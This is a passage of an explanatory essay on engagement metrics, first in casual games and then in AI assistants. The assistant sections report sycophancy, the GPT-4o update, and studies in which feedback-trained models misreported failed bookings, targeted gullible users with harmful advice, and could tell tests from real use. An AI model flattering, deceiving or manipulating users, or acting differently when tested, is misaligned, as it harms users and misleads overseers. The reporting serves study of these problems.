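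A game studio could run the same experiment by offering half its players a daily limit that they couldn't lift until the next day. If many set one, played less and were glad of it a month later, the studio would know that some of their earlier play had been unwanted. If few did, the result would be harder to interpret, because many people never open a settings menu and some underestimate how much they will play. There is some demand for such tools. Ballou and colleagues (2025) mention several apps that help people cut down on games and other apps, including one that is advertised as saving users up to 2.5 hours a day.

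A player can enjoy a game and still want to play it less, like a student who loves every round but wants a limit before her exams. A studio therefore has to measure enjoyment and unwanted play separately, and no single measure in the table below covers both well.

| Measure | What it detects | How it can be gamed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings during play | Interest, fun or frustration at that moment | Ask just after a win | Low, but interrupts the game |
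| Questionnaire on needs and enjoyment | Whether players feel free, capable, connected and amused | Survey only people who still play | Low, but few people reply |
| Heart rate and other sensors | How aroused players are, and when | Add tension that players don't enjoy | High for each player |
| Retention, churn or abandon time | Persistence, whatever its cause | Add streaks, deadlines and gates | Almost nothing |
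| Passion scale or disorder test | Feeling controlled by a game, or serious loss of control | Count only cases severe enough for a diagnosis | Low for a survey, high for clinical interviews |
| Well-being survey joined to logs | Whether play goes with feeling better or worse | Report an average that hides a harmed minority | Moderate, with thousands of replies and careful handling of private data |
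| Regret survey | Play or spending that people would take back | Ask before the regret sets in | Low |
| Offer of a limit | A wish to play less that people will act on | Hide the setting or make the limit easy to lift | Low to build, but may reduce revenue |
| Payment to stop | Habit, if use stays lower after the payments end | Stop tracking people when the payments end | High, with payments and weeks of follow-up |

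## Why more play can leave players worse off

A studio that judges its game by retention can choose the version that fewer people enjoy. Suppose it tests two versions on 100 players each, then asks everyone who came back whether they are glad they played. The figures are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Players who come back, out of 100 | 20 | 24 |
| Share of those who are glad they played | 80% | 55% |
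| Number who are glad | 16 | 13.2 |
| Number who are not glad | 4 | 10.8 |

On retention alone, the studio would choose version B, which brings back a fifth more people than version A. But B leaves fewer players glad and more than twice as many not glad. If B had kept A's 16 glad players and only added four reluctant ones, 67% of those who came back would have been glad. The actual share is lower because B also spoils the game for about three people who would have enjoyed A.

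Some of the players who aren't glad about a visit may be indifferent to it. Even so, B is better for players overall only if a visit they aren't glad about is worth at least 41% as much to them as one they are glad about.

With 100 players in each group, the four-point gap in retention could easily be due to chance, so a test would need thousands. About 100 replies for each version would be enough to detect the gap in satisfaction, provided the people who reply are typical.

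### Impulse and considered preference

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a mathematical model of how people come to use social media and video sites more than they want to. They compare such a site to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because the guests have emptied it. Some guests may love chips, but others may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

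In the model, either impulse or considered preference controls each decision to continue. Impulse depends only on the item a person has just seen. If the item triggers it, she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, she follows her considered preference and leaves if she has had enough. She also uses considered preference to decide whether to visit at all, taking into account the time she is likely to lose to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues treat considered preference as what the person really wants.

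In a match-three game, each item could be a round. The model then needs four quantities:

- v, the average value of a round to a player who still wants to play
- W, the value of whatever else she could do in that time
- q, the chance after each round that she still wants another
- p, the chance that a round triggers the impulse to play another

Her average session length and net benefit are:

rounds per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

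net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the rounds she wants. The second covers the rounds she plays on impulse after she has had enough, each of which leaves her worse off by W. If the net benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the game.

The table applies the formulas to five invented versions of a game, with W set to 1.

| Version | Value of a wanted round | Wanted rounds | Unwanted rounds | Session length | Net benefit |
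|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Levels that stay interesting for longer | 1.5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Stronger impulse | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Much stronger impulse | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Padded with dull tasks | 1.2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

More interesting levels lengthen the session from five rounds to six and raise the player's benefit to 3. A stronger impulse to play also lengthens the session to six rounds but cuts the benefit to 1.5, and the studio sees six rounds in both cases.

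If the studio keeps strengthening the impulse, sessions grow to 7.5 rounds, at which point the player gains nothing from the game. With three unwanted rounds, playing would leave her worse off than not playing, so she stops. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever a company can change only the strength of the impulse, the version with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

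They also worked out that if the version people use most is not the one that benefits them most, it must either trigger a stronger impulse or hold their interest longer while giving them less per item. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos when one short video would be enough. The padded game in the table is another.

Maximizing use is a reasonable strategy if all the content is about equally valuable and none of it triggers much impulsive use. But a change can make a game both more enjoyable and harder to put down. The player may then benefit more at first and less later, while her sessions keep getting longer.

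### What else a company could look at

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra evidence. A company could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, impulse is probably keeping people there. The company could also count its visitors, since longer sessions with fewer visitors suggest that some people have decided to stay away.

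Another option is to interrupt people. A break gives players time to consider whether they want to keep playing. Those who do will continue, and those playing on impulse may leave. A studio could show half its players a plain screen between rounds where they choose whether to play another. If many of them stop there, the game was probably keeping them longer than they wanted.

The model leaves out habit and assumes that people correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit, so its worst outcome is no benefit rather than harm. Someone who expects to play for ten minutes but regularly plays for an hour could be worse off than if she had never installed the game.

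Some psychologists reject the idea of two competing systems. *Before You Scroll Again*, a 2026 study of regretted social media use, describes self-control as a single calculation that weighs expected reward, effort and what a person would give up. Even in this account, long-term goals often lose, because they take effort and their payoff is uncertain. Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion requires only that people sometimes continue when they would rather have stopped.

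There is weak evidence that more play can leave Candy Crush Saga players worse off. Moment, an app that tracks screen time, asked 200,000 iPhone users whether they were happy with the time they spent on their apps. Candy Crush ranked high among the apps that left people unhappy, according to the World Economic Forum's *The mobile apps we use the most may be making us unhappy* (2018). However, people who install such a tracker may already be worried about their phone use. Thrive Global's *The apps that make us happiest* also reports that only about 4% of users in one set of Moment data submitted ratings.

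### Goodhart's law in games

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a measure can fail when someone optimizes it. They call these regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and note that they often occur together.

Regressional failure affects every imperfect measure. It affects retention because retention depends on more than enjoyment, including things such as habit and luck. A studio that picks the version with the highest retention will tend to pick one that also scores high on those other things. If enjoyment explains half of the variation in retention between versions, and the rest is unrelated to it, then when a version's retention is four points above average, only about two of those points come from enjoyment.

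In an extremal failure, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions no longer holds when the measure is pushed very high. People who play more rounds may usually enjoy the game more. But in the earlier calculation for the last level of a match-three game, the boards that maximized rounds also stopped the most people from finishing.

Causal failure occurs when someone raises the measure without affecting the goal. People who like a game tend to visit often, so frequent visits are normally a sign that they like it. A daily reward adds visits directly, but Frommel and Mandryk found that players can regard collecting it as a chore, so the added visits may not mean that players like the game.

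Adversarial failure involves someone with a different goal. If a studio pays its designers a bonus for day-7 retention, the designers could schedule a large gift for day 7 and collect the bonus, even if nobody liked the game any better.

The harm depends on how large the errors in a measure can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, high scores become a less reliable guide, but aiming for them does little harm. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest-scoring options score well mostly because of error, and among those options higher scores go with worse results.

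Small changes to a level probably resemble the mild case. A daily reward may be closer to the harmful case, since it can greatly increase the number of days someone plays without improving the puzzles.

### How repeated tests can produce a manipulative game

*The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) calls A/B testing a mainstay of app and web design. Each test may be harmless on its own, but a studio builds its next version on the variants that won the last round. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a similar form of selection, in which each generation comes from the survivors of the previous one.

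Suppose a studio tests 100 changes a year. Ten would raise retention by making the game more enjoyable, ten would raise it by making the game harder to leave, and the other 80 would have no effect. A two-week test detects eight of the ten changes that make the game harder to leave, because a countdown or a streak works almost immediately. It detects only four of the ten that make it more enjoyable, because players take longer to appreciate them. After three years, the studio has added 24 features that make the game harder to leave and only 12 that make it more enjoyable.

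These figures are invented, but they show how a game can become manipulative without anyone planning it. Nobody compares the current game with the one from three years ago. To measure the combined effect of the changes, the studio would have to keep some players on the old version and ask both groups how they felt about the game.

Testing can also favor kind designs. King found that making level 65 of Candy Crush easier kept players for longer. Not all dark patterns arise by accident, either. In *Dark Patterns*, Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues (2020) trace them partly to the retail industry's long history of deceiving customers.

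### The argument from free choice

Many economists would object that players are the best judges of what is good for them. Nobody has to install a puzzle game, and anyone who dislikes one can delete it and choose from thousands of others. If people keep returning for months, they presumably get something from it. A studio that overrode their choices because of a survey might be acting on players' guilt about gaming rather than on what they want. The studies in which recorded playtime barely predicted well-being also suggest that most play does little harm.

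A studio that looks far enough ahead also has a selfish reason to treat players well. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) makes this point with a mathematical model. People in the model visit a platform more often when they get enough value from it and less often when they don't, so poor recommendations eventually drive them away. Their interest also declines with long use, so even a company that cares only about long-term use has a reason to suggest breaks.

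This argument is strong if players can leave easily and know what they are choosing, the studio plans for the long term, and few players have trouble controlling their play or spending. Casual games only partly meet these conditions.

Someone who plays a puzzle game alone usually loses little by quitting. A player loses more if she has a 300-day streak or if her relatives need her help with their virtual farms. Even a player who can delete a game may be unable to stop for the evening. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people are free to stay away and still have longer sessions than they want.

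Players can find out whether a game is fun by trying it for free, but they know less about what it will cost them later. Pape and colleagues found that players did not seem to plan ahead for gates, and in China few games showed loot box odds prominently on the purchase page. Players also can't allow for difficulty adjustments that the studio hides.

### Does a long view protect users?

The best evidence on time horizons comes from social media and video platforms. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, combined published results with a workshop of specialists from industry and universities. They report two cases in which a short test would have misled the company:

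- Facebook removed some of the quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users, mainly affecting how it treated clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.
- YouTube showed fewer videos that it classed as trashy or like tabloid stories. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

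These results support the argument from free choice, because people did eventually turn away from worse material. But companies typically test a feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, and studios are also tempted to stop early. Whether players come back soon is also a poor measure of enjoyment, since Ballou and colleagues found that satisfying sessions barely predicted whether people played the next day.

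Longer tests do not always favor what people say they like. Several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed instead of one ranked by predicted engagement. Those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return, and the difference lasted for months or years. The ranked feeds may simply have been better, and they also included rules about quality. However, Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the site allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

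A company that plans for the long term could also learn how far it can push people before they quit. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents software that simulates compulsive viewing, mainly to help reduce it. The paper adds that companies could use the same software to "maintain long-term retention without reaching the threshold of burnout". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, use is highest just before people would quit, so such a company has a reason to avoid designs that drive people away, but not ones that leave them barely willing to stay.

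### When a few players supply most of the money

The argument from free choice is weakest for people who have trouble controlling their spending. *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) examines a mobile puzzle game with 2.5 million users, in which loot boxes contained characters that helped players win. Just 1.5% of the players supplied 90% of the revenue.

Amano and Simonov asked whether people bought the boxes to do better in the game or because they liked opening them. The contents are random, so similar players got different characters, and the researchers could compare what they did next. Ordinary players were much more likely to play a level after getting a rare character that would help them. Heavy spenders who already had strong characters hardly responded.

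The researchers then fitted a model of how players choose between playing, opening a box and quitting. For ordinary players, almost 90% of a box's value came from the help it gave in the game, while for heavy spenders, 97% came from opening the box itself. Heavy spenders' tendency to open another box after opening one was also about twice as strong as ordinary players'.

That doesn't prove that heavy spenders had lost control. People can enjoy a thrill and afford it, and the model's estimate of the thrill may include the pleasure of collecting. But in earlier surveys, about a third of the top loot box spenders fell in the problem-gambling category, so it would be unsafe to assume that problem gamblers are rare among the customers who bring in the most revenue.

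Ordinary players restrain the studio somewhat, because they can leave if the game gets too hard. In simulations, a harder game earned more from heavy spenders but led everyone else to play much less, and the existing design balanced the two effects well. However, the risk of losing ordinary players does nothing to limit how much one heavy spender loses on loot boxes.

A spending cap would do so more directly. In the simulations, a cap preserved most of the in-game help that loot boxes gave players and stopped the studio from profiting from people who overspend. A complete ban, with no other changes to the game, would have cut the value ordinary players got from playing by 25.4%. Regulators have to weigh such benefits against the harm from loot boxes, and Ibnat (2024) notes in *Discussion* that this requires understanding how players view them.

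### Wrong target, poor measure or wrong beneficiary

A studio might release version B from the opening example for quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A studio may simply want people to play as much as possible. Electronic Arts's match-three system, for example, counted an extra round as a success whether or not the player enjoyed it. This is the wrong target, and more accurate data won't correct it, so a studio with this aim needs a different one.

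Another studio may sincerely want players to enjoy themselves but judge their enjoyment by retention, which is a poor measure of it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company of this kind, so their result doesn't depend on greed. The company makes people worse off because it mistakes long sessions for satisfaction.

Surveys would help such a studio, but they have limits. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already asked users about individual posts or videos. Only a small share of users see these questions, so companies train software to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported that its predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with people's real answers. A studio that optimized for enjoyment predicted in this way would still be relying on a rough proxy.

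A company can also find a better measure of the wrong target. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximizing clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long term. Watch time was evidently a better guide to whether people would come back, but it may not have been a better guide to whether they were glad they had watched.

Finally, a studio may measure benefit accurately but aim to benefit someone other than the players, such as its owners or advertisers. When the developer in Pape and colleagues' study stopped letting players open gates with stars, more of them paid real money. If a studio makes such a change for the revenue, it may keep the change even if a survey shows that players dislike it. Spending caps and consumer law can help here because they don't rely on the studio's good intentions.

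The studio's response to the survey in the opening example would help show which problem it has. If it took retention as a sign of enjoyment, it should switch to version A once it learns that fewer people are glad they played version B. If it releases version B anyway, players' enjoyment was probably not its main goal.

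## Assistants trained on user approval

Game studios have to make a special effort to find out whether people are glad they played, while companies that make AI assistants routinely collect users' opinions. OpenAI, for example, lets people rate ChatGPT's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and sometimes asks them to compare two answers. These ratings seem to be a better guide than retention to whether a product benefits people, since people can return to a game out of habit but have to decide to rate an answer. But companies also train assistants to produce answers that earn approval, and some answers earn approval without helping anyone.

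### How approval becomes a training target

An assistant runs on a language model, software that first learns to predict how a text will continue. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns such a model into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's responses to prompts and making high-scoring ones more likely.

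People can't score every response this takes, so companies often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict what people would say. In a common version, people compare pairs of responses and the program gives each response a score, r. The chance that someone prefers response A to response B is then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by a point, its chance rises to 73%, and with a two-point lead it rises to 88%. The company adjusts the reward model so its predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible, then trains the assistant to produce responses that score well on it. With thumbs-up data, a similar program can predict the chance of a thumbs-up.

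A reward model trained on user approval predicts whether users will approve of an answer, whatever their reasons. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, agreement will raise the score, and an assistant trained on that score will agree more often.

Companies usually combine approval with other signals. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and compliance with its written guidelines, and says that the weight of each signal shapes the result. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 6 for quality and 9 for approval. With these invented figures, the flattering answer scores higher overall if approval makes up more than a third of the total weight, even though nobody decided to reward flattery.

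### When approval and benefit separate

People usually rate an answer within seconds, but may not find out for months whether it was good advice. They often ask because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell a correct reply from a mistake stated confidently.

People like to hear that they are right. An assistant is called sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge the answers instead of improving the answers.

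The Decoder gives an example from a study of such replies. Someone asked whether it was okay to have left trash hanging on a tree in a park without trash cans. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their trash home because there were no cans. The reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of cans unfortunate. GPT-4o's reply is more pleasant to receive, and the person who left the trash is the one rating it.

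Collecting more ratings doesn't solve this. Careless clicks tend to cancel out in a large sample, but a preference that most users share remains, and a reward model trained on more data will predict that preference more accurately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

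The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an early assessment, the company said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data had probably amplified the shift. Neither of its two public accounts describes a test with the thumbs data removed, so it is unclear how much of the change that data caused.

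Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update despite a few people's unease because users had responded well to it in testing, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so the test relied partly on the same kind of click that OpenAI had used in training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on such a test whether or not its advice has improved.

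The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over the assistant's personality. In the second account, published on May 2, it said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior or personality problems, even if the A/B test looked good.

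### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a company kept training on users' clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, using the ratings directly rather than training a separate reward model. They then collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

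They wrote about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds, in which the simulated users tended to reward bad answers.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | Encouraged it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claimed the booking had succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip |
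| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and having a good time | Left out the risks, so more users tried it |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, showed the same pattern.

Real users wouldn't all reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues changed the mix of simulated users in the first situation. Most now gave sensible ratings, and as few as 2% rewarded encouragement of their harmful plans. The user descriptions contained clues to this difference. For example, some users were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. The trained model encouraged the susceptible users and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when no one was described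 as gullible.

Averages can easily hide this. Suppose the change raises the share of good ratings among the susceptible 2% of users from 40% to 90% and affects nobody else. The overall share then rises by one percentage point, which would look like a modest improvement in an A/B test. Two percent of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been ten million people.

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. First, they mixed in standard safety-training data, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The model scored better on safety tests, but its harmful behavior hardly changed. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking situation, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded,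 but the model steered people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently than it had before training. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in real products. The simulated users may reward harmful answers more consistently than real people would, and the researchers call the third situation unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

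### What agreement does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to sycophantic answers. The researchers first measured how common such answers were in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also picked 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of them, but the models sided with the poster in 51%.

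Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how supportive replies, compared with critical ones, changed people's answers, in points on seven-point scales.

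| Answer | Imagined dispute, 804 people | Imagined dispute, 801 people | Own conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the supportive adviser more. Of those who had received support, 50% apologized or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. Training an assistant on these quality ratings would therefore push it toward the replies that made people less willing to make amends.

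However, some of the difference in the third experiment may come from harsh criticism rather than flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint with the same title that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Nobody had established who was right in the participants' conflicts either, so some of those who became less willing to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes are better evidence of bad advice, since other people had judged the person to be in the wrong.

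People also reported only how likely they were to return. Among game players, good sessions barely predicted who would play the next day, so these answers may not predict actual visits.

Much less is known about long-term effects. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. But the researchers studied only people who reported harm, with no comparison group, so the figure doesn't show that sycophancy caused their delusions, or how often this happens.

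### Novices who did not notice the difference

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task with a measurable result, unlike a personal dispute, where people can reasonably disagree about which advice is better. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors. Every student worked on one program with a chatbot that went along with mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them, in varying order.

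Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. A similar share of their questions to each chatbot was misguided, but the sycophantic one led them further into error. One student asked it about a problem that didn't exist, received irrelevant code, and spent several exchanges trying to make the code run.

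Only seven students noticed a difference related to agreeableness, and several others blamed themselves for asking bad questions. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, so thumbs-up ratings might not have distinguished them. But when asked how much their program had improved, students rated the session with the corrective chatbot higher. A company may therefore learn more by asking users about the result than about the assistant.

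With only 24 students, the study could have missed moderate differences in the ratings. The gap in performance may also be larger than in ordinary use, because a separate program with access to the solutions gave both chatbots a description of what each student misunderstood, which an ordinary assistant would have to infer.

### How later models score

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tests for sycophancy without using human opinion as the standard. The researchers gave seven models 200 posts from the same Reddit forum and asked for an assessment of "the narrator", as if each post were about someone else. They then sent the identical text as the user's own message and checked whether the models still made the same criticisms. These are the results for three of the models, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

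| Model | Narrators judged to be in the wrong, out of 200 | Criticism withheld when the narrator was the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 | 52 (27.7%) |
| GPT-5 | 143 | 58 (40.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 175 | 81 (46.3%) |

Claude had the lowest rate of the seven models and Llama the highest. Changes in the other direction were rare. GPT-5, for example, criticized only about two of the 57 users whose behavior it had accepted when it assessed them as strangers. Some of the criticism may have been withheld simply because the researchers explicitly asked for an assessment only in the first version.

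Most models withheld more criticism when they had information about the user's mood, especially if the user was lonely or distressed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of withholding criticism rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. The models often avoided giving a verdict rather than openly taking the user's side. A distressed person may need a gentler answer but can still need to hear that they are about to make a mistake.

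Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that in its own tests its 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions. Yet one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, withheld more than a quarter of its criticism in Li and colleagues' test, so a model can improve greatly on one measure and still have a substantial problem on another.

Anthropic says sycophancy is "markedly improved" again in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The model appears largely able to tell tests from real use, although Anthropic has found only a modest effect on its behavior so far. If that effect grew, good test scores would be weaker evidence of how the model treats real users.

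### Why companies still want users' ratings

A company that ignored approval would avoid these problems but lose information that is hard to get elsewhere. Only the user knows whether an explanation was too advanced, whether a recipe suited the ingredients she had, or whether the assistant misunderstood the question. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Despite their warnings, Williams and colleagues point out that users' ratings cost nothing to collect and could help an assistant adapt to different people.

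If an assistant has a million conversations a day and users rate 1% of them, the company gets 10,000 ratings a day, on every subject people ask about. Expert reviewers who spent ten minutes on each conversation would need about 1,700 hours to produce the same number.

Approval is most informative when people can check the answer themselves. A user has good grounds for a thumbs-up after running a piece of code and seeing it work, but not after just hearing that she was right to stop speaking to her sister.

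Some people also want affirmation and may benefit from it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users found flattery irritating or harmful, but people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming answers for emotional support. Noshin and colleagues therefore argue against removing such behavior entirely. These accounts don't show whether the support helped in the long run, and the same groups may be the most at risk from an assistant that never disagrees. An assistant can still comfort people without endorsing everything they plan to do.

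### Remedies and their results

A company can give more weight to raters who can check the answers. Besides knowing more, paid experts are harder to manipulate individually, because the model usually has no information about who will rate its answer, whereas a user reveals a lot about herself in conversation. But paid raters make mistakes too. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others in which training on their ratings led models to mislead people into approving wrong answers.

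A company could address a different weakness by asking people a month later whether they had followed the advice and were glad they did. Far fewer would reply, and other events in the meantime could affect their answers. OpenAI's plan to emphasize long-term satisfaction is a step in this direction, but neither of its accounts includes results. Software could predict the answers of people who don't reply, but at least one social media platform found its predictions of survey answers unreliable.

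Training directly against sycophancy seems to work at least partly, judging by Anthropic's results. The increase in discouraging answers suggests that companies should measure unwarranted criticism as well as unwarranted agreement. An assistant that criticized everyone would do very well on a test that counted only unwarranted agreement.

Warning users appears less promising. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, some people were told that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. They trusted the AI less, but its support affected their judgment just as much. Making the tone less friendly didn't reduce the effect either. Users can avoid some of the problem by describing their situation as someone else's, as some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study did, but this only helps those who already suspect flattery.

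In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and overruled its experts' doubts. Separate tests that can block a release would have addressed the most obvious gap. Such tests are independent only if the company leaves their results out of training. They also need to cover conversations like those used in training, which Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting because they found that general tests missed harm aimed at a few users. Even in those conversations, the AI judges they tried recognized open encouragement of harmful plans but often missed subtler steering.

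A company could combine this with Li and colleagues' method by giving the assistant the same problem as a stranger's, as a confident user's and as a lonely user's. It could then hold back any version of the assistant that gave the lonely user a more favorable verdict than it gave the stranger, even if users in the A/B test preferred that version.

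## Assistants tuned on usage

An AI company can also judge its chatbot by measuring how long people talk to it and how many come back. These usage signals cover everyone, including people who never rate an answer. Game studios rely on the same kind of measurement, and its weakness in both cases is that someone may keep using a product without being glad of it.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

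The closest match to game tuning is an experiment on Chai, an app where people chat with AI characters that play friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested whether selecting the chatbot's replies to keep users engaged made more of them return.

The developers started with GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They trained a second, even smaller model to predict which replies would engage a user, using data from 50 million partial conversations and records of what each user did next. For each new message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed the one that the second model scored highest.

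User behavior determined which replies counted as good, so nobody had to label them by hand. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user continued the conversation; in another, if the user did not press the button for a different reply; and in a third, only if both were true. The team gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one that received unselected replies.

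| What made a reply count as good | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user carried on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user did not request a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users normally came back on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the second and third versions are hard to tell apart, but both probably did better than the first.

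The version that lengthened conversations the most therefore raised retention the least. A request for a different reply is a fairly direct sign of dissatisfaction, and avoiding replies that prompt such requests brought people back even though it barely lengthened their chats. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that people who had very long conversations with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, started fewer of them. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that a company can't assume long sessions lead to loyal users.

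Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars. About 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they barely distinguished good replies from excellent ones. Choosing replies likely to earn four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while avoiding replies likely to earn one star lengthened them by 8.7%.

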